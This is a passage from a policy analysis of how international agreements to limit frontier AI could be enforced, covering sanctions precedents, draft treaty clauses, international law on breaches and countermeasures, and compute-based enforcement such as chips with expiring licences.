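The EU's rules require governments to keep their budget deficits below 3% of gross domestic product (GDP), and originally allowed fines of up to 0.5% of GDP for countries that use the euro. The maximum fine for Germany in 2003 would have been about €11 billion. France and Germany both broke the limit that year, but the EU's finance ministers voted to suspend the proceedings against them. Some of those ministers could expect to need similar leniency later, and a fine would also have increased the deficit it was meant to reduce.

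In 2011 the EU made it harder to block fines for breaking its deficit rules. A fine proposed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, would now stand unless a large majority of ministers rejected it. When Spain and Portugal broke the rules in 2016, the Commission recommended a fine of zero. The new voting rule had shifted the reluctance to punish from the ministers to the Commission. A 2024 reform cut the basic fine to at most 0.05% of gross domestic product every six months. By then, the EU had never fined a country for its deficit.

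The main problem was again credibility, and the size of the fines probably made it worse. The EU did impose smaller sanctions. It fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 and Austria about €27 million in 2018 because regional authorities had misreported their finances. In 2012 it also imposed a linked sanction, voting to suspend €495 million of development aid to Hungary, but withdrew the decision three months later, after Hungary acted on its deficit. Hungary was easier to punish than France or Germany because it was smaller and received far more from the EU budget than it paid in. The fines for misreporting suggest that governments find it easier to punish a false report than a policy they might want to adopt themselves.

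### Management or punishment

Sanctions played a small part in most of these agreements, and some scholars conclude that they rarely matter. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued in the early 1990s that states usually comply with treaties and that breaches are seldom deliberate. The text may be ambiguous, the government may lack the means to comply, or economic conditions may have changed. For such cases they recommended consultation, technical and financial help, and openness about what each state is doing. They also warned that punishing a minor breach can start a long exchange of retaliation, and that usually only major powers can impose sanctions, which is consistent with Antigua's experience.

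Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states comply well with treaties but dispute the explanation. They imagine a school official who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes. The official concludes that rehearsals are useless, but those orchestras have switched to easier music. In the same way, states may comply without enforcement because they choose treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues call the amount of change a treaty requires its "depth".

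They illustrate the link between depth and punishment with two states that would each charge 100% tariffs without an agreement. Deeper cuts bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits do. With a discount factor of 0.95, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs the threat of a two-period suspension, and even permanent suspension can't support a cut deeper than about 37%. As in the earlier models, the punishment has to outweigh the violator's gain, regardless of the harm to the victim, and it would have to be larger if monitors missed some violations.

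Their evidence comes from arms control and trade treaties. The SALT II agreement on nuclear arms allowed each superpower to increase its weapons by 50–70%, and both observed limits close to what they had already planned. In trade, governments made sanctions more automatic when they agreed to deeper cuts. The GATT had authorised retaliation only once, because the accused country could block it, and members ended that veto when they founded the WTO. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required large sacrifices but had little enforcement, and its members broke it repeatedly. One Japanese battleship was 95% heavier than announced, a gap that ambiguous treaty wording is unlikely to explain.

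The argument that deep treaties need enforcement is weaker for the treaties at the end of the Cold War, which cut arsenals deeply with few provisions for sanctions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing and the country might have disarmed anyway. This reply makes their theory difficult to test, because if they can reclassify any deep treaty that succeeds without enforcement as shallow, no treaty could count against the theory.

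They also cite research that describes the Montreal Protocol as shallow, because companies had already planned many of the early cuts. That may be true of the original text, which required members to halve their use of CFCs. The argument is less convincing for the later amendments, which required a complete phase-out and extended it to developing countries. Russia's case supports both sides. The government seems to have lacked money more than willingness to comply, but the aid came with trade restrictions and a deadline.

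Limits on frontier AI would be deep by this definition, because the leading states would give up something they are now racing to obtain. High compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with compute limits. The managerial approach is more promising for safety commitments that require little sacrifice, such as reporting test results, and for handling an alarm before anyone knows its cause. Consultation gives a government that has accidentally set off a false alarm a way to explain itself.

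### Why stronger enforcement can delay agreement

Deep agreements may need strong sanctions, but these can make the agreements harder to reach. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) points out that states have to choose among many possible agreements before they can enforce one. As in the repeated-game models, states that care about the future are easier to hold to an agreement. But Fearon argues that they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, since they will live with those terms for longer.

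Suppose two versions of an AI agreement are possible. One gives state A 6 units per period and B 4, and the other does the reverse. A can accept 4 now or hold out for 6, but neither state gets anything until one gives in. At a discount factor of 0.5, A would rather accept the worse version than wait even one period for the better one. At 0.9 it would wait up to three periods, and at 0.99 up to 40. If B reasons the same way, both may hold out for a long time even though either version would be better for both than no agreement.

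In Fearon's model the delay comes from concern for the future, but strong sanctions could also cause delay by making bad terms harder to escape. A state might sign an unfavourable agreement if it could leave as easily as Canada left Kyoto, but refuse it if leaving meant a trade embargo. For AI, the problem would be acute in negotiations over how to divide the permitted compute, because a cap that froze current shares would preserve the leader's advantage. Members could reduce the stakes by agreeing to renegotiate the shares every few years, but they would then expect less from future cooperation, so the threat of losing it would deter them less.

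### Threats that nobody had to carry out

Large datasets of economic sanctions seem to test more directly whether punishment works. The 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, contains the best-known older collection and rates 34% of its 204 episodes as at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape had already checked 40 successes from an earlier edition and accepted only five. He rejected the others most often because military force had decided the outcome. The fourth release of the Global Sanctions Database has 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023, but both collections cover sanctions that states actually imposed.

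Imposed sanctions are a biased sample because they exclude the cases where the threat of sanctions was enough. Suppose that 100 governments consider a forbidden weapons programme and the threat of sanctions deters 70 of them. The other 30 go ahead because they depend little on trade, and sanctions then persuade three of them to stop. A dataset of imposed sanctions would show a success rate of 10%, although sanctions had prevented or ended 73 of the 100 programmes.

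Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi reduced this bias by including threats in their TIES dataset, which has 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Daniel Drezner had found that many disputes ended at the threat of sanctions, and that the targets in those disputes conceded more than targets that waited for sanctions to begin. But even a dataset that includes threats omits governments that never started a programme because they expected sanctions.

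Nicholas Miller looked for these hidden cases in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). In 1976 and 1977, the US Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries that traded in certain nuclear technology without safeguards. Miller finds that sanctions have since done little to stop weapons programmes already under way, but that fewer states have started one, particularly among those that depend on the United States for trade or security. The states that still pursued nuclear weapons were mostly isolated ones with little to lose from sanctions, which is why imposed sanctions look ineffective.

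This is the strongest statistical evidence here in favour of linkage, because the United States threatened to cut off economic and military aid to prevent a nuclear violation. It is not conclusive, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the norm against nuclear weapons were also gaining strength. The threat was also not fully credible. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 but waived the law in 1981 because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Linkage gives a government more ways to punish a violation, but using them can mean sacrificing its other interests.

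None of these datasets measures how often sanctions fall on an innocent state. Iraq shows how harmful that can be. The UN imposed sanctions after Iraq attacked Kuwait, and kept them in place until the invasion of 2003 because Iraq could not show that it had disarmed. It had secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but kept no convincing proof.

Miller's result would also apply unevenly to AI. A threat to withdraw American trade or protection might deter a middle power from hosting a secret cluster. It would deter China less, since China does not rely on the United States for its security. No state has comparable leverage over the United States.

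## What draft AI treaties and international law say about responding to violations

The strictest draft agreement, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, has the most detailed clauses on suspected violations. Its drafters, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to stop states from building AI far smarter than people until someone knows how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text with notes on precedents. When the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still saw no political will for such an agreement.

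An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and others could join later. A technical body would run the monitoring and pass everything it learned to both governments. The draft sets out four main responses to violations, which differ in who can start them.

| Response | Trigger | Who decides | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powering chips off | Monitors cannot be sure how the chips are being used | Technical body | Inspectors check that the chips stay off |
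| Challenge inspection | "Credible information" about dangerous AI activities | Council, by consensus | At most 20 a year in any one state |
| Extra monitoring, loss of hardware or a call for sanctions | A finding that a member broke the agreement | Council | No stated standard of proof |
| Sabotage, seizure or military attack | "Credible evidence" of a forbidden project, or of an imminent one | Any member | Last resort, necessary and proportionate, with a review afterwards |

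Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a state worried about another member would normally begin by asking that member for an explanation. The member would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. Scher and colleagues borrowed this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an answer. They hope the short deadlines will persuade members to wait for a ruling before acting alone. Many of the numbers are provisional, and a related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, describes its own as best guesses.

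The voting rule for inspections is a more serious weakness. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection that one member requests goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it within 12 hours. The MIRI draft reverses this by requiring consensus for each inspection, and the inspection clause does not exclude the accused from the vote. The United States or China could therefore block any inspection of its own data centres. But an attack needs only one government that believes it has credible evidence. If China blocked an inspection, the United States would have to choose between doing nothing, imposing its own sanctions and attacking, without the information an inspection could have provided.

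The draft also requires roughly as much evidence for an inspection as for an attack, although the history of arms control is a reason to require much more for an attack.

A wrongly attacked state would get little help. The Council would review the attack and, if it found the attack unjustified, could respond as it would to any other violation. The review articles do not provide for compensation. An attack is supposed to end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has stopped, when the target gives up or destroys the chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed. An innocent state has no forbidden activity to stop, so the quickest way for it to end the attack might be to surrender chips it was using legally.

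The rule on powering chips off is better suited to uncertain cases. It applies when monitors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, so nobody has to accuse anyone of a violation, and the operator can switch the chips back on once the monitors are satisfied. Idle data centres are expensive, so the technical body would still need to keep its false-alarm rate low.

Under the MIRI draft, members could leave only if extraordinary events threatened their supreme interests, and they would have to give 12 months' notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also considers withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. The MIRI draft would require a departing state to hand over or disable its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment, and other members could still attack it if it started a forbidden project. This clause is meant to stop states from escaping penalties by leaving,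 as Canada did under the Kyoto Protocol. It also makes joining riskier, because a state that came to distrust the monitors could not leave with its data centres intact.

### Courts, safety institutes and hotlines

Other proposals would give the decision to a body less dependent on the two leading powers. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, includes an international commission to supervise AI development and a tribunal to settle disputes. A wrongly accused state could contest the accusation before the tribunal, whereas the MIRI draft largely leaves such disputes to the Council. But a powerful member can disable a court it dislikes, as the paralysis of the WTO's Appellate Body shows.

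A tribunal also needs a violation clear enough to rule on. National regulators under pressure from domestic industry might under-report one training run and accept a weak safety test for the next model. Each lapse could look too small to justify a case, even if together they let a company exceed the limit.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require rigorous oversight of AI development above a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit developers' models, security and management. According to *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a post announcing the proposal, the institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A pause is fairly easy to reverse, and the institutes could impose one based on a system's risks without proving that anyone had cheated. They would still have to agree on which risks are unacceptable.

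International lawyers have begun to press governments harder for binding rules. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that the warnings from AI companies' own leaders call for urgent legal work. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Its second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

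How severe the responses need to be depends on whether states would gain by cheating. If each state prefers restraint whenever the other holds back, neither gains by cheating, and the agreement needs hardly any sanctions. The main danger would then be a false alarm that convinced one side the other had stopped holding back. If each would rather race ahead while the other waits, restraint is rational only under threat of a response. Salib expects China to reject any deal that would leave it permanently in second place, which suggests that at least the state that is behind is tempted to race ahead.

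An international court for AI is a long way off. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, thinks emergency measures such as the planned US-Chinese channel for AI incidents may be the most that countries can currently agree on. A hotline could let an accused government offer an explanation within hours, but it cannot establish whether the explanation is true.

### Sabotage without a treaty

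States might also try to deter one another without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, and that this threat should discourage such bids. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in this position. The responses would escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and finally to physical attacks on data centres.

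Under this approach, each government decides for itself what counts as a threatening project and how much evidence it needs. A wrongly sabotaged state would have no procedure for clearing itself. Hendrycks and colleagues do recommend making the order of escalation clear, building data centres away from cities and using inspections to reduce misunderstandings. With these measures, the arrangement would start to resemble an arms control agreement.

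Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), objects that governments could badly misjudge a rival's progress. They might overlook an advance in algorithms that needed no new data centre, or mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance. Supporters of the strategy reply that frontier projects employ many people and have poor security, so spies would learn a lot about them. That may be true today, but a state that expects sabotage has good reason to improve its security, and the improvements would look suspicious.

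The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than the name suggests. A government retaliates for a nuclear strike after the strike has unmistakably happened, but it has to sabotage a rival before the rival succeeds, so it must rely on a forecast. A government that thinks its last chance to intervene is approaching has a reason to act early, while its evidence is still poor.

Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that rivals might take extreme preventive action against the United States if they believed AI could give it overwhelming power, even if that belief were wrong. They suggest that the United States could reduce this risk by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival.

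### Suspending the agreement after a breach

International law has general rules for broken treaties, which apply unless a treaty replaces them with its own. The main ones are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. China is a party to it. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states suspend or end a treaty after a "material breach", which means repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In a treaty between two states, the wronged state can suspend or end all or part of it. In a treaty with more than two parties, the others can do so by unanimous agreement, and a state especially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.

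Another rule, which seems especially suited to arms control, applies when a breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others. Any of them may then suspend its own obligations. A secret training run above a compute cap would probably qualify, since each member accepts the cap only because the others do. One false alarm could release every member from its limits, as with the joint suspension in the repeated-game models.

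The Vienna Convention requires a state to give three months' notice before acting on a violation, except in cases of special urgency, and to seek a peaceful settlement if the accused state objects. A breakout would surely count as urgent. If a safety report were late, the three months would give members time to find out what had happened.

A state may not end a treaty just because it suspects a violation or sees another party preparing for one. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its part of the work in 1989, so Czechoslovakia began building a substitute on its own territory that would divert most of the river. Hungary announced in May 1992 that it was ending the treaty, and Czechoslovakia began diverting the water that October. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had acted too early, because Czechoslovakia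 did not break the treaty until it diverted the water.

By the same reasoning, a state that builds a huge data centre has not yet broken a limit on training runs. An AI agreement can avoid this problem by making the preparations a violation too. The MIRI draft requires states to put every cluster larger than 16 H100s under monitoring, so an undeclared cluster above that size is a breach before anyone uses it.

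### Countermeasures

A state can also respond with a countermeasure, which means breaking one of its own obligations to the violator in a way that would normally be illegal. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions for countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Courts often treat these articles as a statement of existing law, although they are not a treaty.

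A countermeasure must aim to get the violator to comply, and it should be reversible as far as possible. It must also be proportionate to the injury, given the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. The injured state must first ask the violator to comply, then announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. It must end the countermeasure once the violator has met its obligations, and it may not use force.

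These conditions often rule out the minimal sufficient sanction. Deterring State B required threatening it with a loss of about 22 units. If its secret run harmed State A by only 6, a countermeasure that large would be hard to justify as commensurate, although the reference to gravity leaves some room for argument. B could also end the countermeasure by stopping the run. It would still owe A reparation, but the amount would again depend on A's injury, not on how likely B was to escape detection.

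The court in the Danube case enforced the limit on the size of countermeasures. Hungary had broken the treaty by abandoning its share of the work, and Slovakia, which inherited the dispute, argued that diverting the river could be justified as a countermeasure. The court disagreed because the diversion deprived Hungary of its fair share of a river the two countries had in common.

International law allows a state to respond to a breach in one area with a countermeasure in another, though the International Law Commission notes that a measure in the same or a related area is more likely to be proportionate. A tariff imposed to punish a breach of an AI agreement could itself violate WTO rules. The state imposing it would probably invoke the WTO's exception for essential security interests. WTO panels have held since 2019 that they can review such claims, but the United States disputes this.

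Several states could respond to a violation together more easily than in the WTO. If a breach of a compute cap undermines every other member's reason to comply, all of them count as injured under the International Law Commission's articles, and each may take countermeasures.

Members can also agree on stronger remedies in advance, because special rules in a treaty take precedence over most of the general ones. An AI agreement could provide that a member proven to have carried out a secret run loses a fixed part of its compute allowance for two years, even if it stops the run at once. Without such a clause, members could act to restore compliance but would have little legal power to deter violations.

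### When the finding is wrong

Suppose that A takes a countermeasure against B and later learns that B had complied. A's good faith is no excuse. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that relies on its own assessment does so at its own risk. Because B committed no breach, A's countermeasure violated A's own obligations. A must stop, restore the earlier situation if it can, and pay for the remaining damage, including provable lost profits. Until it does, B may take countermeasures against A.

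This rule protects innocent states in theory, but it could prolong a dispute. If neither government accepts the other's account, each will regard its own measures as lawful and the other's as a new violation. A court could settle the dispute only if both governments consented. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so an AI agreement would need its own clause sending such disputes to judges or arbitrators.

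Whether B can claim anything also depends on whether A had promised what it took away. A state may withdraw a benefit it never promised, even for poor reasons. The United States has no duty to supply China with AI chips today, so it could refuse an export licence on a false suspicion without breaching an obligation. If an agreement guaranteed B a supply of chips, wrongly withholding them would be a breach, and B could claim compensation.

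A good appeals procedure would make a heavy sanction much easier to accept. At the original error rates, B loses an average of 1.1 units per period to false alarms if it complies. Suppose appeals cleared 80% of innocent states and compensated them in full, but also cleared 10% of guilty ones. The sanction needed to deter B would rise only from 22.2 to 22.7, while its average loss from complying would fall to 0.2. If the states that imposed the sanction had to pay the compensation themselves, they might become more reluctant to act, which is an argument for a common fund.

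If an innocent state stopped its permitted training for six months, its rivals could gain a lead that no payment would remove. Extra compute might compensate the state better than money, if it stayed within limits the other members considered safe.

### Force and self-defence

The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other, except in self-defence or when authorised by the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Article 51 recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen, but training an AI model is not an armed attack as the term is usually understood.

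Scher and colleagues argue in their draft that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because superintelligent AI would threaten everyone and could arrive quickly. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack or treat it as aggression. They might be able to consent to such attacks in advance, though lawyers disagree about how far that consent can extend. They cannot consent for anyone else, so the promise would give them no new right to attack a state that has not joined. The UN Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

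Israel made a similar argument in 1981, when it said it had bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor to prevent a future nuclear attack. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but set neither an amount nor a procedure for collecting it. In a 2011 study in *International Security*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the raid led Iraq, whose earlier efforts had been hesitant, to begin a determined, secret weapons programme. Other scholars credit the raid with delaying an Iraqi bomb.

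The victim of a mistaken strike can be left without compensation. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. US officials said a soil sample contained a chemical used to make nerve gas, and they described the attack as self-defence after the bombing of two American embassies. No convincing public evidence of weapons production at the factory emerged. The US government later released the owner's frozen bank accounts, but American courts dismissed the claims for compensation because they would not second-guess the president's choice of a military target.

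### How sure a state should be before it attacks

Scher and colleagues would keep force available because of the harm a single missed breakout could do. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and no later sanction could reverse a takeover by an AI system. They also think some leaders will wrongly see superintelligence as a prize, and that only the prospect of losing the project by force would deter them. They put the threat in the agreement's text because a clear threat deters better than a vague one, and because the text can then limit the use of force. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, Scher cites precedents in arms control but warns the audience not to think of the proposal as a normal treaty.

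A mistaken attack could also be irreversible, especially between two nuclear powers. Suppose missing a breakout would be ten times as bad as attacking an innocent state. A government that weighed only these two mistakes would attack whenever it thought the chance of guilt was above 1 in 11, or about 9%. At the middle threshold in the earlier example, about 18% of alarms are real if one state in a hundred cheats. The government would therefore attack after every alarm, and more than four fifths of its attacks would hit states that had complied.

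That calculation makes force look better than it is, because it assumes that an attack always works and does no harm when the target is guilty, although a guilty state can retaliate too. If an attack stops the breakout only half the time and is equally dangerous whether or not the target is guilty, the required chance of guilt rises to 20%, and the government should not attack after an ordinary alarm. But if a missed breakout were a hundred times as bad as an attack, the government should attack even at a 2% chance of guilt. People who disagree about force may therefore agree about the monitoring and differ mainly over how likely a breakout is to end in catastrophe.

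The government might not have to make this choice if there is time for an inspection before the response window closes. Under the MIRI draft, a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision. The twenty hidden sites in the earlier example would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. That would not by itself be a catastrophe, since Scher and colleagues note that developers have already released models trained with four or five times as much compute. The sites would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so a low limit gives members time to check an alarm before the run becomes much more dangerous.

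Better algorithms would shorten the time needed to train a dangerous system in secret, because they let developers build more capable systems with the same compute. Scher and colleagues would ban research on such algorithms for this reason, but they admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could be hard to find. If members came to believe that a dangerous system needed only days of hidden training, a government that could not get inspectors in quickly would be under strong pressure to attack first.

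## Ways to link access to compute with safety commitments

Governments would have less reason to consider force if they could threaten a loss that was large, quick to impose and easy to undo. Several proposals would use compute for this purpose. Depending on the proposal, a state that broke a safety commitment would lose permission to train larger models, time on a shared cluster, access to new chips or the use of chips it already had. No AI agreement has yet used any of these designs, so the timings below are rough estimates.

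| Design | Trigger | Loss | Reversal | Cost of a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip supply that depends on safety standards | Expulsion or loss of certification | New chips and export markets | Weeks to months | Slower growth, though existing chips keep running |
| Limits that rise with evidence of safety | Reviewers reject the evidence or cannot agree on it | Permission for a larger training run | As soon as reviewers accept the evidence | A delayed project |
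| Shared compute for members | A finding against a member | Time on the shared cluster | Hours or days | Interrupted work |
| Chips with expiring licences | Approvers do not renew the licence | Use of installed chips | Minutes after approvers sign | Idle data centres, and failures in services that rely on them |

### Chip supply that depends on safety standards

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with poorer members, and keep advanced chips and cloud computing away from states that could undercut the rules. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software. The threat has some force because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

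*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which an international organisation would certify countries, not companies, after checking that their laws met minimum standards and that their regulators enforced them. Certified countries would refuse to import products that used AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell chips to that country.

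To keep its own certificate, a country might have to write these trade restrictions into its law. Enforcement would then be the default, and a government would have to get the rules changed to avoid it. This addresses the reluctance to punish seen in the models. But automatic enforcement looks dependable only against small states. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a key state could set off a cascade of exits. If auditors wrongly withdrew certification from the United States or China, the other members would have to choose between cutting off a main trading partner and abandoning the rule.

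Civil aviation offers a precedent for linking access to safety commitments. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and can bar their airlines if they don't. Countries also help one another comply. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff. Trager and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over aviation.

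A cut in supply does more harm the longer it lasts. Suppose every state's stock of chips doubles each year. Missing one month of deliveries would leave a state with about 6% less compute, and missing six months would leave it with 29% less. A brief pause in deliveries while members investigate a suspected violation would therefore do little harm. If the suspicion proves false, members can send the missing chips, though the state will not recover the lost time.

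### Limits that rise with evidence of safety

An agreement could instead start with a low compute limit and raise it as developers show that larger systems are safe. *Part III* of a series on AI chips with built-in controls (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) sketches a version that might follow a major accident. Chips would block all large workloads at first, and the rules would then allow particular types of work as evidence accumulated.

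Here a false alarm means that reviewers fail to clear a safe system. The developer has to wait, but its existing models keep running. Clearing a dangerous system is the worse mistake, because lowering the limit afterwards does not remove a model that already exists. Under Aarne and Petrie's strictest version, members could not lower the limit, since updates could only loosen the rules. That would protect users from abusive restrictions, but better algorithms could make runs below the original limit dangerous. The draft agreement described by the MIRI Technical Governance Team addresses this by letting the technical body change thresholds immediately when delay would be risky. The change would last 30 days unless the Council objected.

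The compute limit can rise for all states together or for each state separately. If it rises separately, a false alarm leaves the accused state behind its rivals, and each state has a reason to find fault with the others' tests. If it rises for all together, a failed test holds every state back, which gives states more reason to share safety research but also more reason to agree to accept weak evidence. A common limit seems better if independent reviewers judge the evidence.

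### Shared compute as a benefit of membership

The MIRI team would give members access to the coalition's clusters for socially useful work. O'Keefe lists related benefits, including subsidised use of frontier models and capacity reserved for running them, and adds that a state that breaks the agreement should not be able to keep the chips or model weights it received. Renting out cluster time meets this requirement because the host can end access within hours and restore it just as quickly. A developer that saved its progress would lose little in a short interruption.

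Access to compute makes membership more valuable and gives the other members something to take away, like the Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries. In the earlier example, the chips that State B received were worth 15 units, but deterring it required a loss of about 22. If access to a shared cluster were worth another 8 units, the members could deter B without tariffs by threatening to withdraw both.

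However, the host can also cut off a state that has kept to the agreement over an unrelated dispute, and it may learn secrets from the work other states run on its clusters. This design suits middle powers better than the United States or China, because it would put little pressure on states with large clusters of their own.

### Chips with expiring licences

Aarne and Petrie's main proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would restrict chips that a state already has. Each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant casing with a small security processor, which would block work that broke the rules. An expiring permission could work like this:

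1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores the public keys of the approvers, probably major states or groups of states, in the security processor.
2. The approvers sign an update that contains the current rules and an expiry date, perhaps one to three months away.
3. The security processor checks the signatures and tracks the date with its own clock.
4. If no valid update or extension arrives in time, the chip stops working or falls back to a basic set of permitted uses, such as small workloads.

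The approvers could also license each device separately and refuse to renew a suspected violator's licences. Nobody would have to enter the data centre to enforce the sanction.

These licences are particularly useful when a government reports that chips have gone missing. The others may suspect that it has moved them to a secret site. If they refuse to renew the licences for those chips, a state that hid them can no longer use them. This harms an innocent state less than almost any other sanction, because a state that really lost the chips has no use for the licences.

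A false alarm could be very expensive for a working data centre. An expiry date also creates a new source of error, because chips could stop just because negotiators failed to agree on the next update. Aarne and Petrie would therefore require every approver to sign new rules but let a smaller share of them extend the old ones. Letting chips fall back to basic uses would also reduce the damage, although they expect early versions of the technology to lack this feature.

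The number of approvers who must refuse before a chip stops affects both kinds of error. Suppose that three approvers judge independently, and that each refuses a licence to 10% of honest states and 80% of violators. If g is the gain from cheating, the results are:

| Chips stop if | Honest state loses its licence | Violator loses its licence | Minimal sufficient sanction | Average cost to an honest state |
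| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any approver refuses | 27% | 99% | 1.4g | 0.38g |
| Two refuse | 2.8% | 90% | 1.2g | 0.03g |
| All three refuse | 0.1% | 51% | 2.0g | 0.002g |

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states might be enough to keep a chip running, as in the last row. This protects against abuse, but a violator with one loyal ally among them would never lose its licence, and a violator that was one of these states could sign for its own chips. Requiring signatures from a majority of the states, excluding the accused, would probably work better, provided they did not all rely on the same faulty intelligence.

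### Which agreement gives the first defector the least advantage

Hardware could also just report how a state uses its chips, with governments deciding on any punishment. To compare this with chips that block forbidden work, Aarne and Petrie ask how much a state would gain by being the first to break the agreement.

They model a race between two blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, and winning the race is worth W. Losing is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe, which happens with probability q if the race restarts. If the first bloc to defect wins with probability p when there is no catastrophe, the agreement is stable when

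W × (1 − q) × p < 1

With W at 1.5 and q at 10%, neither bloc gains by defecting as long as p is below 74%. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%. If q is above 1 − 1/W, or a third when W is 1.5, defecting does not pay even for a bloc that is sure to win. (The paper gives this last limit as 1/W, which does not follow from its own inequality.)

When chips only report, the victim of a violation can drop its own restrictions as soon as it finds out, so p stays fairly close to 50%. When chips block forbidden work, a bloc that secretly learns to disable the controls can race ahead while its rival's chips are still restricted. Aarne and Petrie conclude that the agreement without built-in enforcement would probably be more stable, unless a violation could win the race or cause a catastrophe within hours, which they did not consider plausible in 2025.

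Aarne and Petrie's model leaves out false alarms, which make the agreement less stable. If there were a 30% chance that a mistaken accusation would eventually restart the race on even terms, compliance would be worth only 0.90 and the threshold for p would fall from 74% to 67%. The risk is probably greater when chips only report, because states can then respond immediately to a false alarm as well as to a real violation. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that states might consider a catastrophe worse than losing to a rival. If losing were worth 0.3, the threshold without false alarms would be 68%.

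A mixed system could reduce both dangers. Chips could block only the largest unauthorised training runs and report other uses, so a false alarm would not immediately free every state to start a huge run. Members would also need a tested way to release everyone's chips together if one of them disabled the controls.

### What governments have tried

The AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration announced in January 2025, is the closest any government has come to these designs. It divided the world into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close American allies faced almost no restrictions, states under an arms embargo could not buy the chips, and most other countries fell in between. According to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule capped the number of chips that companies could deploy in each country in the middle group. Companies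 from allied countries could place up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing power in any one of these middle-group countries if they met strict security standards.

The rule therefore tied access to chips to a kind of safety commitment, mainly about securing chips and model weights. Industry groups objected that it would divide supply chains and discourage the use of American technology (FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*). On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule (BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025)). Since the US government never enforced the rule, we don't know whether the offer of chips would have improved security.

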